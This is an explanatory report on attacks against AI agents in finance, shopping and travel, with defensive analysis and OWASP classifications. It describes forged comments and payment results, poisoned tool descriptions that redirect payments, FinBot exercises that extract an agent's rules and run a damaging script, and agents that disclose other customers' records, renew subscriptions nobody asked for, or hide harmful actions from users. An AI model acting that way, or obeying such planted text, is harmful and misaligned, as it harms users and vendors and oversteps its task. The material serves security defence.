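- **A wrong button.** They asked three browsing agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, to summarise the reviews on a shop page. A planted review contained a fake "Read More" button with the reference number of the real "Buy Now" button, and the agents clicked "Buy Now". OpenAI's Atlas browser resisted because it gives buttons random reference numbers.
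- **A wrong author.** They asked coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to apply a fix suggested by a project's maintainer. A stranger's comment contained a second, forged comment that appeared to come from the maintainer, and the agents ran the stranger's command.
- **A wrong record of the agent's own work.** The same coding agents had to review a proposed change to some software and merge it if it was sound. The proposal's description contained a forged record of the agent having already fetched the code, with harmless code as the result. The agents approved the harmless version and merged the malicious one.

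The researchers also sent emails that made ChatGPT and Claude name the wrong sender. This attack is the most relevant to a finance team, which may treat a payment request differently if it seems to come from a known supplier.

An attacker has to know how the agent formats its data, which is easy with open-source tools because anyone can read their code. For some cloud services, the researchers had to coax the model into revealing the format, which won't always work. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed to the researchers that the attack is valid. Choi said nobody had told the team of any fix, and there was no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

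### Tool descriptions that change a single value

A tool provider can also leave the user's task in place and change one detail of it. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) studied descriptions that make a model fill in an argument with a value the attacker has chosen. In its example of a payment tool, a poisoned description changes the recipient, so a payment the user asked for goes to the attacker.

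Here the agent makes the call the user expects, whereas in Microsoft's pattern it fetched thirty invoices that nobody had requested. The tool's code and the formal list of arguments it accepts are unchanged. In a log, the payment would look normal to anyone who didn't know the intended recipient.

Dai and colleagues tested the idea on 109 tasks from three existing collections, which cover 33 real MCP servers and include some financial tools. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called the intended tool with exactly the attacker's value and none of five detectors flagged the description. The success rates, averaged over six models, were 93.8%, 81.5% and 63.8% on the three collections.

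The two higher figures rest on only 16 and 18 tasks. The requests in those collections also left the value open, so the model needed one and the description supplied it. In the third collection, which had 75 tasks, users stated the value they wanted. Dai and colleagues attribute the lower rate to this, though the detectors also caught more of the descriptions there. Naming the recipient in a request therefore seems to help, but is far from a guarantee.

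The detectors struggled because the descriptions were short and read like ordinary documentation. A tool description is supposed to explain how to fill in the arguments, so text that does this doesn't look suspicious. The researchers left one detector out of the study, which flagged at least 85% of harmless descriptions in every collection.

Retraining a model on examples of the attack worked better, cutting the attack's success rate from 84.4% to 37.8%. But the model became worse at choosing the right tool when nobody was attacking it, with its score falling from 93.3% to 78%.

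### Who must be compromised, and whether the task still completes

The routes place very different demands on an attacker, and they leave different traces for the user.

| Route | Whom the attacker must compromise | What happens to the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| Stored record | nobody | in ForcedLeak, the agent carried it out along with the attacker's |
| Incoming email | nobody | no user is waiting; the agent handles the email as the attacker wants |
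| Description that requests extra data | the tool provider, or someone who can update its server | it completes, and extra data leaves with it |
| Forged data | nobody | it completes, based on false facts |
| Description that changes a value | the tool provider, unless the company installs a tool the attacker published | it completes with the wrong value |

Strangers can attack through forms, tickets and email without breaking into anything, so a platform should expect many potential attackers. Attacking through a tool description is usually harder, because the attacker has to take over a provider, work for one, or publish a convincing imitation of a popular tool and wait for companies to install it. But one changed description can reach every company that uses the tool, while a planted order reaches only the people whose agents read it.

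Users tend to notice failures, so an attack is harder to spot when the task still completes. An analyst who gets a sensible answer about a supplier has no reason to look further. A platform can still catch some of these attacks by comparing what the agent did with what the user asked for. A search of every customer record in response to one email would stand out, as would the unrequested invoice in the shipping-address attack.

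That comparison fails if only a value is wrong. If the lamp maker asks for an invoice and the agent drafts one to the wrong address, the action matches the request. The lamp maker could catch the error at an approval step, but only if the screen shows the address and the lamp maker knows what it should be. In Choi and colleagues' test of Anthropic's coding agent, the approval message described the stranger's command as the maintainer's suggestion, because the model that wrote the message had treated the forged comment as genuine. An approval screen is more useful if ordinary software fills it in from the original records, so that the approver sees who actually wrote the comment or where the money will go.

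## What can a dishonest vendor make the agent do?

Besides typing to the agent, a dishonest vendor can submit invoices, company details and documents, which a platform's other agents may read later.

OWASP built FinBot, a deliberately vulnerable vendor-management platform, so that people could practise such attacks and the defences against them. OWASP's April 2026 announcement, *FinBot CTF Is Live*, explains that a malicious vendor's data can reach administrators' agents and affect other vendors. (CTF stands for "capture the flag", a type of hacking contest.) The platform runs in a web browser, uses invented data and awards points when a forbidden outcome occurs.

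Oakley and Modalavalasa (2026), in *OWASP FinBot Lab*, a guide to a three-hour workshop, list six agents:

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator | passes tasks and context to the other agents |
| Onboarding | evaluates new vendors |
| Invoice | approves or rejects invoices |
| Fraud and compliance | reviews vendors and reads their documents |
| Payments | pays vendors |
| Communication | sends vendors notifications |

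The agents' tools come from five MCP servers. FinDrive stores documents, FinStripe makes payments, FinMail handles email, TaxCalc calculates tax, and SystemUtils runs scripts and diagnostics on the server. Vendors also have a chat assistant, which can use FinDrive, FinMail and SystemUtils.

### An invoice that argues for its own approval

When a vendor submits an invoice, FinBot stores the invoice's description in its database. The invoice agent later fetches the description, and the software copies it unchanged into the model's input.

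In the first exercise, the vendor uses this field to learn the agent's private rules. The vendor words the description like an internal audit or compliance directive, and the agent includes the rules in a summary that the vendor can see. The rules cover the amount above which a person should review an invoice, how a vendor's trust level affects the decision, and whether the agent should favour speed or caution. If the agent favours speed, the vendor learns that a story about urgency might work.

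In the second exercise, which uses those rules, participants register a company with a vague line of business so that the vendor gets a low trust level. A real fraudster would prefer a high one, but low trust makes the exercise harder. Participants then submit an invoice for more than $10,000 with a plain description, which the agent will probably reject or hold for a person to review.

Next, the vendor submits an invoice for the same amount, due tomorrow, with a description that gives an urgent business reason to pay, such as an executive's prior approval or a penalty for delay. The vendor succeeds if the agent approves it. Oakley and Modalavalasa's slides present this as the same vendor and amount with different framing, but the due date has also changed. The agent considers due dates, so the wording may not explain the whole difference in outcome. Participants can keep rewriting the description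 until one works, and the guide gives no success rate.

A blunt command to ignore the rules also works, but the participant loses half the points for using one. The persuasive version is harder to filter because it needn't contain a command. It gives the agent a false reason to make a decision the agent is allowed to make, and honest vendors sometimes have urgent invoices too.

The attack is possible because the $10,000 limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, and other text the model reads, including the vendor's story, can lead the model to ignore it. If the approval tool rejected any invoice over $10,000 from a low-trust vendor, the story would make no difference.

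### The older FinBot

An earlier demo, also called FinBot, had a single agent. OWASP's *FinBot Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF) Application* describes a version focused on goal manipulation, or attacks that change an agent's goals. The two versions are easy to confuse, partly because a detailed analysis of the older code appeared a month after the new platform launched.

That analysis, Praxen's *FinBot Analysis Report* (2026), compares the demo's code with 15 written rules for its agent. The agent processes invoices for a fictional company, CineFlow Productions, using five tools and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The code fully enforced only one rule, which required the agent to record each decision and its reasons.

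The demo's function for approving an invoice marked it as paid without checking the amount or the vendor's status. The code didn't require the fraud check to run first. A detector searched descriptions for known injection patterns, but a match raised a flag without blocking approval.

These details apply only to the demo, but the 2026 platform shares the general weakness. Oakley and Modalavalasa explain that its invoice agent can also approve transactions without a fixed authorisation check in the code.

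### Another vendor's files

FinBot's third exercise needs much less persuasion. The website shows a vendor only their own files, but the chat assistant can list other vendors' files and then delete one when the vendor asks.

The website checks who owns each file before showing it, but the assistant calls FinDrive's tools directly. Its session can reach files across the whole platform, and FinDrive doesn't check which vendor made the request. Security specialists call this flaw an *insecure direct object reference*, in which a program hands over a record to anyone who supplies its identifier.

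To award the points, FinBot compares the deleted file's owner with the logged-in vendor. The delete tool could have made the same comparison before deleting anything.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal condition for a confused deputy that fits this exercise. Let *R* be the set of permitted pairs, each made up of a party and a resource that the party may access. An authenticated user has turned the agent into a confused deputy if the agent accesses a resource for which

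(user, resource) ∉ *R* but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*

In FinBot, the agent can open a competitor's file that the vendor isn't allowed to open. An ownership check would therefore stop the file deletion. It would not stop the shipping-address attack, because the agent used only records that the vendor was entitled to see.

FinBot's vendor assistant can also run scripts on the server, though a vendor has no reason to need this. Persuasion matters again here because the model rejects obviously dangerous requests. In the fifth exercise, the vendor first asks for something harmless, such as a report on disk usage, and then presents a damaging script as routine maintenance. Oakley and Modalavalasa explain that the first request makes the model less likely to refuse the second. An ownership check wouldn't help much because the attack depends on excessive agency, which here means that the assistant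 has a tool its job doesn't require.

### Getting other people's records by asking for them

The security company Tenable found a similar gap in a travel agent it built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The agent let customers book trips and view and change reservations (*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk*, 2025). Tenable gave the agent restrictive instructions and filled its records with invented names and card details.

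The agent at first wouldn't list its tools, but it did after the researchers used a variant of a known injection. Getting the records was easier and took, in Tenable's words, "No tricks, no hacks". The researchers asked for reservations 23 to 25, and the agent returned the card details for all three.

Tenable had tried to prevent this by choosing a tool that fetched one reservation at a time, but the model called it three times. A limit of one call would not have fixed the main problem, because a customer could still have asked for any single reservation by guessing its number.

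Models sometimes refuse requests like this, but they may be more careful about changing data than about disclosing it. Pixelworx's *AI Agents Don't Know Whose Data They're Looking At* recounts a developer's test of three models in a fake online shop. When the tools didn't check who owned an order, the most advanced model refused every request to cancel a stranger's order but looked up the stranger's order every time. With the check added, none of the three models disclosed a stranger's order, and customers could still ask about their own.

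A larger experiment shows that resistance to injection doesn't necessarily make a model careful with ordinary requests. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that worked with hotel records. Each agent was handling a request for one hotel, but its credential also covered another. The tool took a hotel's identifier as an argument, and the server checked that the credential covered that hotel.

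The researchers gave the agents normal-sounding business reasons to look at the second hotel. In 26 of 41 trials, the agent requested the second hotel's data and got it. Some agents raised a concern about authorisation but supplied the data anyway. One asked the user to confirm that they had clearance, but included the figures in the same answer.

Anthropic's Claude models supplied the data in response to all 18 business requests. With the same tool, they resisted all 26 attempts to get the data by injection, half typed to the agent and half planted in records it read. The three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 refused all 15 of their business requests and every injection. Their refusals show that a model can sometimes make up for a missing limit, but a platform that relies on this has no guarantee that its next model will behave the same way.

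Baig and colleagues point out that the 26 disclosures "did not require a model to be fooled". Whether each would count as a breach depends on what the requester was allowed to see, and a model can't determine that from a plausible reason typed into a chat.

This experiment also differs from FinBot in that the hotel server had an ownership check, whereas FinDrive had none. The check worked as written, but it approved the requests because it compared the hotel with everything the credential covered, which was more than the task required. The same could happen at Quayside if the agent used one credential for all vendors, because a check that tested only whether the agent could read an order would always approve a competitor's order.

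### A free trip and an unpaid flight

Tenable's travel agent also let the researchers change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. The agent needed an editing tool so that customers could change their dates or the number of guests. But the tool could write to every field in a reservation, including the price.

Tenable calls the request that changed the price a prompt injection, but its wording matters less than the fact that a customer's agent had permission to edit prices. An ownership check wouldn't have prevented the price change, because customers are allowed to edit their own reservations. The tool also needed to limit which fields they could change.

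An attacker can also fake a payment to get something for free. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes such an attack on Varda, a travel-booking agent that the security company Akamai invented for the purpose. Varda searches for flights, takes payment and then books. Its instructions forbid it to confirm a booking without a successful payment on record, and its booking tool requires a transaction number.

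The attacker first learns the rule about payment from Varda's refusals, and learns from a genuine purchase what the payment tool returns when it succeeds. The attacker then searches for a flight costing $602.24. The search has to happen just before the attack because the booking tool needs an offer number that soon expires, and the forged payment has to match the current price.

The attacker next types a message containing a fake success result from the payment tool, with an invented transaction number, and a fake reply in which Varda accepts the payment and prepares to book. When the attacker asks for the ticket, the model mistakes both for earlier parts of the conversation, concludes that its rule is satisfied and calls the booking tool.

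The server that handles flights then receives a real offer number and a transaction number in the right format. It cannot look up the transaction, because the designers assumed the agent had already confirmed the payment. The server therefore issues the booking even though nobody has paid.

This is close to the forged data that Choi and colleagues studied, except that the attacker is the agent's own user. The attack worked because the model accepted the forgeries and the server didn't check the payment. A model that detected the forgeries would have stopped this attempt, but the attacker could try again with different wording. If the server looked up the transaction number in the payment records, the attack would fail regardless of wording, because the payment doesn't exist.

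Amit asserts that a model can't distinguish its own earlier output from an attacker's imitation. Ye and colleagues' experiments make that kind of confusion plausible, but Amit doesn't name a model or say how many attempts succeeded. Some models might reject a payment result that arrives inside a user's message, but the booking server would still be flawed.

### Why the check is often missing

A company that adds an agent to an existing website may assume that the website's checks will still apply, and the software it uses to build the agent may not add new ones. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents or give them tools. Each lets a developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a particular call, with its particular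 values, is authorised.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap by giving LangChain a prepared tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The account number was in the right format, so LangChain ran the call against a mock payment system. No model took part, so the test didn't measure how often a model would produce such a call. The study also didn't cover how Stripe's remote service works internally, and that service may have its own checks. But the study shows that developers who use these toolkits have to add the check themselves.

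OWASP, Tenable and Akamai designed the agents they attacked. Their examples show what a dishonest user can do if certain checks are missing, but not how many agents in real use lack those checks. A case at Meta shows that a missing check can also harm real users.

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts with the help of Meta's AI support assistant. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker asked the assistant to link a new email address to someone else's account. The assistant then sent that address a code the attacker could use to reset the password. According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April, Meta discovered it on 31 May, and it affected 20,225 people. That number may be somewhat too high, because Meta told Nebraska's attorney general that its count for the state could include people who had reset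 their own passwords.

A security researcher quoted by Krebs on Security compared the attack to talking a human support worker into granting access. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta instead says that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in separate code kept the system from properly verifying that the email address belonged to the account.

Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) argues that a support worker might have noticed a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email and refused. It argues that companies have long relied on staff to catch such requests and never put the checks into software, so replacing the staff with an agent removes the checks. The same could happen with refunds, orders and prices. This may well be true of many companies, but it doesn't quite fit Meta's account, in which the check existed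 but was faulty. If Meta is right, a model that was harder to fool could have prevented the takeovers only by refusing a kind of request that Meta had built the tool to handle.

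## Why is tool misuse classed as a separate kind of attack?

CyberArk's attack began with text in an order, Tenable's with a plain request for other people's reservations, and Microsoft's invoice pattern with an update to a rented tool. In each case, the agent used a tool it was allowed to use. OWASP gives this its own category, though the category overlaps with several others and its drafters argued about its limits.

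### From excessive agency to tool misuse

Excessive agency was sixth in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on large language models (LLMs). *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The cause could be a planted command, a badly written prompt or a weak model.

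A system can therefore have excessive agency before anyone attacks it. OWASP traces the problem to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, and gives the example of an assistant that summarises incoming email using an add-on that can also send email. An attacker's email makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The developer could fix this without making the model better at recognising the attacker's email, by choosing an add-on that only reads mail, giving the assistant read-only access to the mail service, or making the user press "send" on every message.

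OWASP published a new edition of its top 10 security risks for LLM applications in August 2026. Excessive agency now ranks third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

*Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, lists tool misuse as threat T2. It defines tool misuse as attackers manipulating agents into abusing their tools through deceptive prompts or commands, while "operating within authorized permissions". Tool misuse is an attack, whereas excessive agency is a weakness that an attack may exploit. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker gets a booking system to reserve 500 seats instead of one. In another, a customer-service agent retrieves records of high-value customers and emails the records out.

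OWASP accepts that excessive agency partly covers T2, but gives T2 a separate entry because agents can chain tools, remember earlier sessions and hand work to other agents. Chaining matters most for an agent that handles orders and invoices. The email assistant had a function it didn't need, which the developer could remove, but Quayside's agent needs both `read_balance` and `send_invoice` because vendors ask for balances and invoices. Neither tool is excessive for the agent's job as a whole, but an attacker can combine them to send a vendor's balance to a stranger.

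OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025 and ranked Tool Misuse and Exploitation second, as ASI02. Sotiropoulos (2026), the list's chair, explains in *Agentic Security* that agents use legitimate tools in harmful sequences that remain "in policy". In one example, a tool accepts plain-language requests to clear out old items. An attacker's input makes the agent treat current records as old and delete them, and the agent then emails the affected data to an outsider.

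ASI02 is broader than T2 and, unlike T2, doesn't require an attacker. *OWASP ASI02* (Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues), a guide from the AI evaluation company Galileo, lists four possible causes: prompt injection, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), unsafe delegation between agents, and ambiguous instructions. ASI02 also covers an agent that runs up costs by repeating the same call in a loop, which OWASP's threat guide treats as a different threat, resource overload.

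### What separates it from its neighbours

Attacks on business tools often involve four other categories in the agentic list. The examples below are from Sotiropoulos's slides. GitHub is a service where developers store code, and Auto-GPT was an early experimental agent.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack (ASI01) | the agent pursues an attacker's aim | hidden text in an email thread turns a request for a summary into sending the thread and its attachments to an outsider |
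| Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02) | the agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | the agent deletes current records as "old" and emails the data out |
| Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | the agent acts with authority it shouldn't have | a powerful GitHub credential leaks to a lesser agent, which makes private code public |
| Agentic supply-chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) | an outside component changes the agent's behaviour | a tampered GitHub tool returns output suggesting further actions, and the agent carries them out |
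| Unexpected code execution (ASI05) | the agent runs code it shouldn't | a web page gets Auto-GPT to run a script that escapes from its isolated environment |

Goal hijack and tool misuse are the hardest to tell apart. In both examples, an attacker's text makes an agent send out data through a messaging tool. Goal hijack is the change in the agent's goal, and tool misuse is what the agent then does with its tools. OWASP's threat guide mentions "agent hijacking", in which an agent takes in manipulated data and performs unintended actions, under both tool misuse and goal manipulation.

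Still, goal hijacking and tool misuse can happen separately. The bank assistant that Blue41 tested pursued an attacker's aim when it showed a customer a phishing message, but it didn't need a tool to send anything. Choi and colleagues deceived coding agents with forged records. Those agents kept to their assigned task of reviewing a proposed change, but misused their merge tool because they had the facts wrong.

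The drafting discussion for ASI02 is the best guide to the boundary between tool misuse and identity abuse. M and Goodman submitted a first draft for review on GitHub in *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md*. Their leading example was an email summariser that could also delete and send messages. A reviewer asked whether this was just a classic permissions problem. The reply was that it was "ABSOLUTELY a permissions problem" but belonged in the category because an agent decides how to use the permissions.

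The discussion also produced a test for cases where one agent gets another to do something harmful. If the first agent pretended to be someone else, for example with a forged credential, the case is identity abuse. If it only persuaded the second agent to do something that agent was already authorised to do, the case is tool misuse. If both happened and the pretence made the misuse possible, identity abuse is the primary cause.

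M and Goodman distinguished tool misuse (ASI02) from supply-chain compromise (ASI04). In tool misuse, an agent has "a legitimate, trusted tool but uses it unsafely", while a poisoned or malicious tool belongs under supply-chain compromise. The published category seems to follow this distinction less strictly. Bhavsar and colleagues list seven attack patterns under ASI02, including poisoned tool descriptions and malicious tools with names that resemble trusted ones. They also include chains of individually harmless calls, which the drafters had agreed to remove after a reviewer said they belonged under identity abuse.

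Code execution attacks also overlap with tool misuse, because running code may be one of the agent's permitted tools. FinBot's vendor assistant misused such a tool when it ran a damaging script presented as maintenance. An agent that can only list orders and create invoices has no tool for running code, so this overlap doesn't arise.

OWASP has also given the same incident different labels. An attacker inserted an instruction to wipe the user's system into the public code of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and Amazon unknowingly published it in an update. The instruction failed to run as intended. The list's announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), uses this incident as an example of tool misuse. OWASP's threat guide, updated that month to match the list, presents it as a supply-chain attack. Both labels are reasonable, since "supply-chain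 attack" describes how the instruction arrived and "tool misuse" describes what it told the assistant to do.

The label can also depend on who takes the last step. In one of the threat guide's scenarios, planted text makes a business's AI assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and an employee then pays the wrong account. OWASP classes this as human manipulation because the employee made the payment. If the assistant had made the payment with a tool, tool misuse would fit better.

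### How MITRE and OpenAI divide the same attacks

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS breaks an attack into tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (the ways of achieving them). It lists prompt injection, invoking an agent's tools and sending data out through a tool call as separate techniques.

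An analyst using ATLAS could record all three for the shipping-address attack without choosing between them. This avoids much of the argument about overlap, because an attack normally involves several techniques. OWASP's lists are shorter and easier to use when a company is deciding what to check first. The two approaches can work together. For example, *Living off the Agent*, an analysis by the network security company Aviatrix, maps ASI02 to ATLAS and argues that an agent's tools need as much scrutiny as a privileged user's account.

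OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) lists eight classes of attack or failure for companies to test for. Prompt injection is one class. Tool misuse and excessive agency together form another, which OpenAI describes as "Approved capabilities combine into an unintended business effect". OpenAI calls the classes illustrative and "not a formal mapping".

OpenAI's advice to companies shows most clearly why tool misuse is classed separately from prompt injection. For prompt injection, companies should check that untrusted content can't authorise sensitive actions. For tool misuse and excessive agency, they should check that the agent's use of tools, including chains of actions, stays within its task. An agent could pass the first check and fail the second if an honest user's vague request led it to do too much, while the agent in CyberArk's demonstration would have failed both.

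### Does the list count one attack twice?

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection has topped OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications three years in a row. A reasonable objection to a separate category is that tool misuse is merely what happens after an injection succeeds. CyberArk planted one piece of text and got one harmful invoice, so a company that recorded both a prompt injection and a tool misuse would be counting the same attack twice. Bhavsar and colleagues defend the separate category, but they too say that injection is often the trigger and tool misuse the consequence.

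One reason to class tool misuse separately is that agents can misuse tools without an injection. In Baig and colleagues' hotel experiment, agents running Anthropic's Claude models resisted every injection but answered plausible business requests for another hotel's data. A critic could call this an identity problem, since the agents' credential covered a hotel that the task didn't involve.

OpenAI's guide has an example that avoids this difficulty. An agent that processes invoices detects that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to pay for a renewal so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be permitted, but renewing means entering into a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. The example is hypothetical, and it falls under ASI02 but not T2 because there is no attacker. It shows that an agent can misuse a tool even when nobody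 has planted text or stolen a credential. According to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, an agent can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve.

Defenders of the category also point out that every call in a harmful sequence may pass its permission check. NHI Mgmt Group's *Tool misuse in agentic apps exposes a missing policy layer* describes an agent that reads a database, writes a file and sends an email. Each step passes the identity checks, but together they leak the data. (NHI means "non-human identity", such as the account a program uses to log in.) The example is a good reason to separate tool misuse from identity abuse. The objection about prompt injection still stands, because an injection could have caused the whole sequence.

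A better reason to class tool misuse separately is that it has different remedies. A company can reduce injections by training models to ignore planted commands or by filtering their input. It can reduce tool misuse by limiting what each call may do, and those limits hold even when the model follows a planted command. A payment lookup in Akamai's booking server would have been one such limit.

But OWASP also recommends limits on tools as a remedy for excessive agency, so one could object that it has listed the same problem twice. OpenAI's decision to combine the two gives this objection some support. However, the tool misuse category adds a focus on how tools are combined. Removing unnecessary tools reduces excessive agency, but Quayside's agent would still need its balance tool and its invoice tool, and someone would still have to decide when it may use them together.

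The separate category is therefore useful as a reminder to test what an agent can do with the tools it needs. It is a poor way to count attacks, because one incident can belong to several categories. Labelling may also affect how common prompt injection appears to be. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection ranks first despite relatively few recorded incidents. The number may be low because people record an incident by its effect, such as a data leak, without establishing the cause.

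### Does every attack come back to identity?

If an agent's identity appears in every attack vector, as Lazarovitz claims, then identity would be a more fundamental category than tool misuse. NHI Mgmt Group's *OWASP Agentic Top 10 puts identity at the center of AI risk* similarly calls tool misuse a form of access abuse and advises companies to treat an agent's credentials as the real security boundary.

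An agent without access to orders or invoices can't misuse them, so any harmful tool call depends on some permission. Every useful tool call does too, so this fact alone doesn't help a platform decide which permission to remove.

The shipping-address attack would have passed ordinary identity checks. Access control could still have stopped it if the agent's permissions had depended on the request as well as on the vendor's identity. Lazarovitz's claim is more convincing if "access" includes what the current task requires. NHI Mgmt Group supports this broader reading in its article on tool misuse, arguing that static permission checks don't account for sequence, context or intent.

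Even then, some attacks fit poorly, such as Blue41's phishing message in the assistant's own answer. In Dai and colleagues' example of a redirected payment, the agent needed permission to pay, so restricting that permission would have helped only if the restriction specified who could receive the money.

### Three cases under several labels

The table applies the agentic list to CyberArk's shipping-address attack, Microsoft's changed tool description and the FinBot exercise in which a vendor deletes another vendor's file. None of the three involves unexpected code execution.

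| Case | Goal hijack | Tool misuse | Identity and privilege abuse | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping address | yes: planted text gave the agent a new aim | yes: a working invoice tool sent out bank details | arguable: the agent had an invoice tool that the request didn't need | no |
| Changed description | yes: the new text added an aim to the analyst's question | yes: the agent sent thirty invoices through an approved tool | no: the analyst was entitled to see the invoices | yes: an update altered an outside component |
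| Another vendor's file | no: the agent did what the vendor asked | yes: a working delete tool removed the wrong vendor's file | yes: the agent could reach files that the vendor couldn't | no |

If a company has to choose one main label, it can ask which change would most reliably have prevented the harm. In the shipping address case, that change is a limit on the invoice tool, so tool misuse fits best. In the case of the changed description, it is a review of the update before the agent uses it, so supply-chain compromise fits better. OWASP's treatment is less clear-cut. Its threat guide puts a scenario about misleading tool descriptions under the abuse of protocols such as MCP, but the scenario's title begins with "Tool Misuse".

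The FinBot case is the hardest to classify. It is tool misuse under M and Goodman's test, if that test extends from agents to human users, because the vendor used a genuine login and asked the agent to do something it was able to do. It also fits Sotiropoulos's description of identity and privilege abuse, in which an agent inherits more authority than it should have, because the agent could reach files across the whole platform. Identity and privilege abuse is probably the more useful main label, since the missing safeguard was an ownership check. Recording the case as tool misuse as well would help the team that maintains the delete tool find it, and that team could add the check.

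## How often do these attacks succeed, and how much do filters help?

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Published rates for attacks on agents range from zero to almost 100%. Much of the spread comes from how researchers set up their tests, particularly what the attacker knows, how many attempts they get and what counts as reaching the goal.

### Planted commands in a simulated bank

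*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the set of simulated tasks that Choi and colleagues later used for their forged records. The set contains 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. One of its four settings is a bank, where the agent works with accounts and transactions. Each test combines an ordinary request with an attacker's goal, and the attacker's text appears where an outsider's words normally would.

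When the agent finishes, AgentDojo uses ordinary code to check whether money moved in the simulated bank. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that this avoids using a language model as the judge. AgentDojo also checks whether the agent can carry out the attacker's goal when a user asks for it. Without that check, an agent too weak to make a transfer would appear to have resisted the attack.

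The bank is the closest of AgentDojo's four settings to Quayside. But Debenedetti and colleagues describe the original attacks as relatively simple, and GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all of them in Choi and colleagues' experiment. AgentDojo makes attacks too easy in one respect, because it doesn't limit the length or format of the planted text, while an address field usually does.

### When the attacker runs a tool server

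*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests a more powerful attacker, who runs an MCP server that the agent already uses and can write every part of the server's tools, including names, descriptions, arguments and results. The attacker can also plant text in data that harmless tools retrieve, but can't alter the user's request or the model. The researchers ran 2,000 attack cases on ten models, using working tools for jobs such as travel planning and team management. An attack counted as successful if it left the intended change in the agent's workspace, for example in a file of private data.

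On average, 40.35% of the attacks succeeded. Rates for individual models ranged from 19.74% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to 60.94% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

The type of attack mattered even more. The most successful type added an unnecessary argument to a tool, such as the name of the agent's model. Agents supplied it in 76.5% of cases. GPT-5 supplied it in 98.75%, but obeyed tool results disguised as user messages in only 0.33%. If Quayside's invoicing provider added an argument for the vendor's balance, a model that ignores planted commands might still fill it in.

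Text planted in retrieved data is the closest match to the shipping-address attack. It worked in 20% of cases on average, but the rate was 75% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and zero for five of the other models. Some of those five probably scored zero because they were too weak to carry out the attacker's task. Llama 3.1 8B completed only 34.1% of its users' tasks while under attack.

In a 2026 competition with 13 models, the more capable ones were slightly harder to attack, though the relationship was too weak to be statistically significant. Who trained the model seemed to matter more. These results don't support, as a general rule, Zhang and colleagues' earlier conclusion that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at using tools and following instructions.

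### Paying the public to attack

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a prize contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Indirect injections had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. When the goal was to make an agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. These rates can't be shares of all attempts, because 62,000 out of 1.8 million is only about 3.4%. An attacker who plants text in an order therefore seems more likely to succeed than one who types to the agent.

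The 2026 competition is more informative about agents with business tools. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The company Gray Swan ran the competition with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. In each scenario, a user had asked the agent to do an ordinary task, and the attacker could write in one place the agent would read, such as a message or a product review.

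Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that used business and household tools (4.82%) than against agents that wrote code (2.51%) or operated a computer screen (3.13%). The 18 tool scenarios included healthcare and home automation as well as online shopping and finance, and Dziemian and colleagues don't publish a separate figure for each.

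Unlike a buyer on Quayside, the participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single exchange.

But the definition of success lowers the measured rate. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it in its answer to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Quayside would count an attack as successful once the bank details had leaked, even if the agent told the lamp maker about it.

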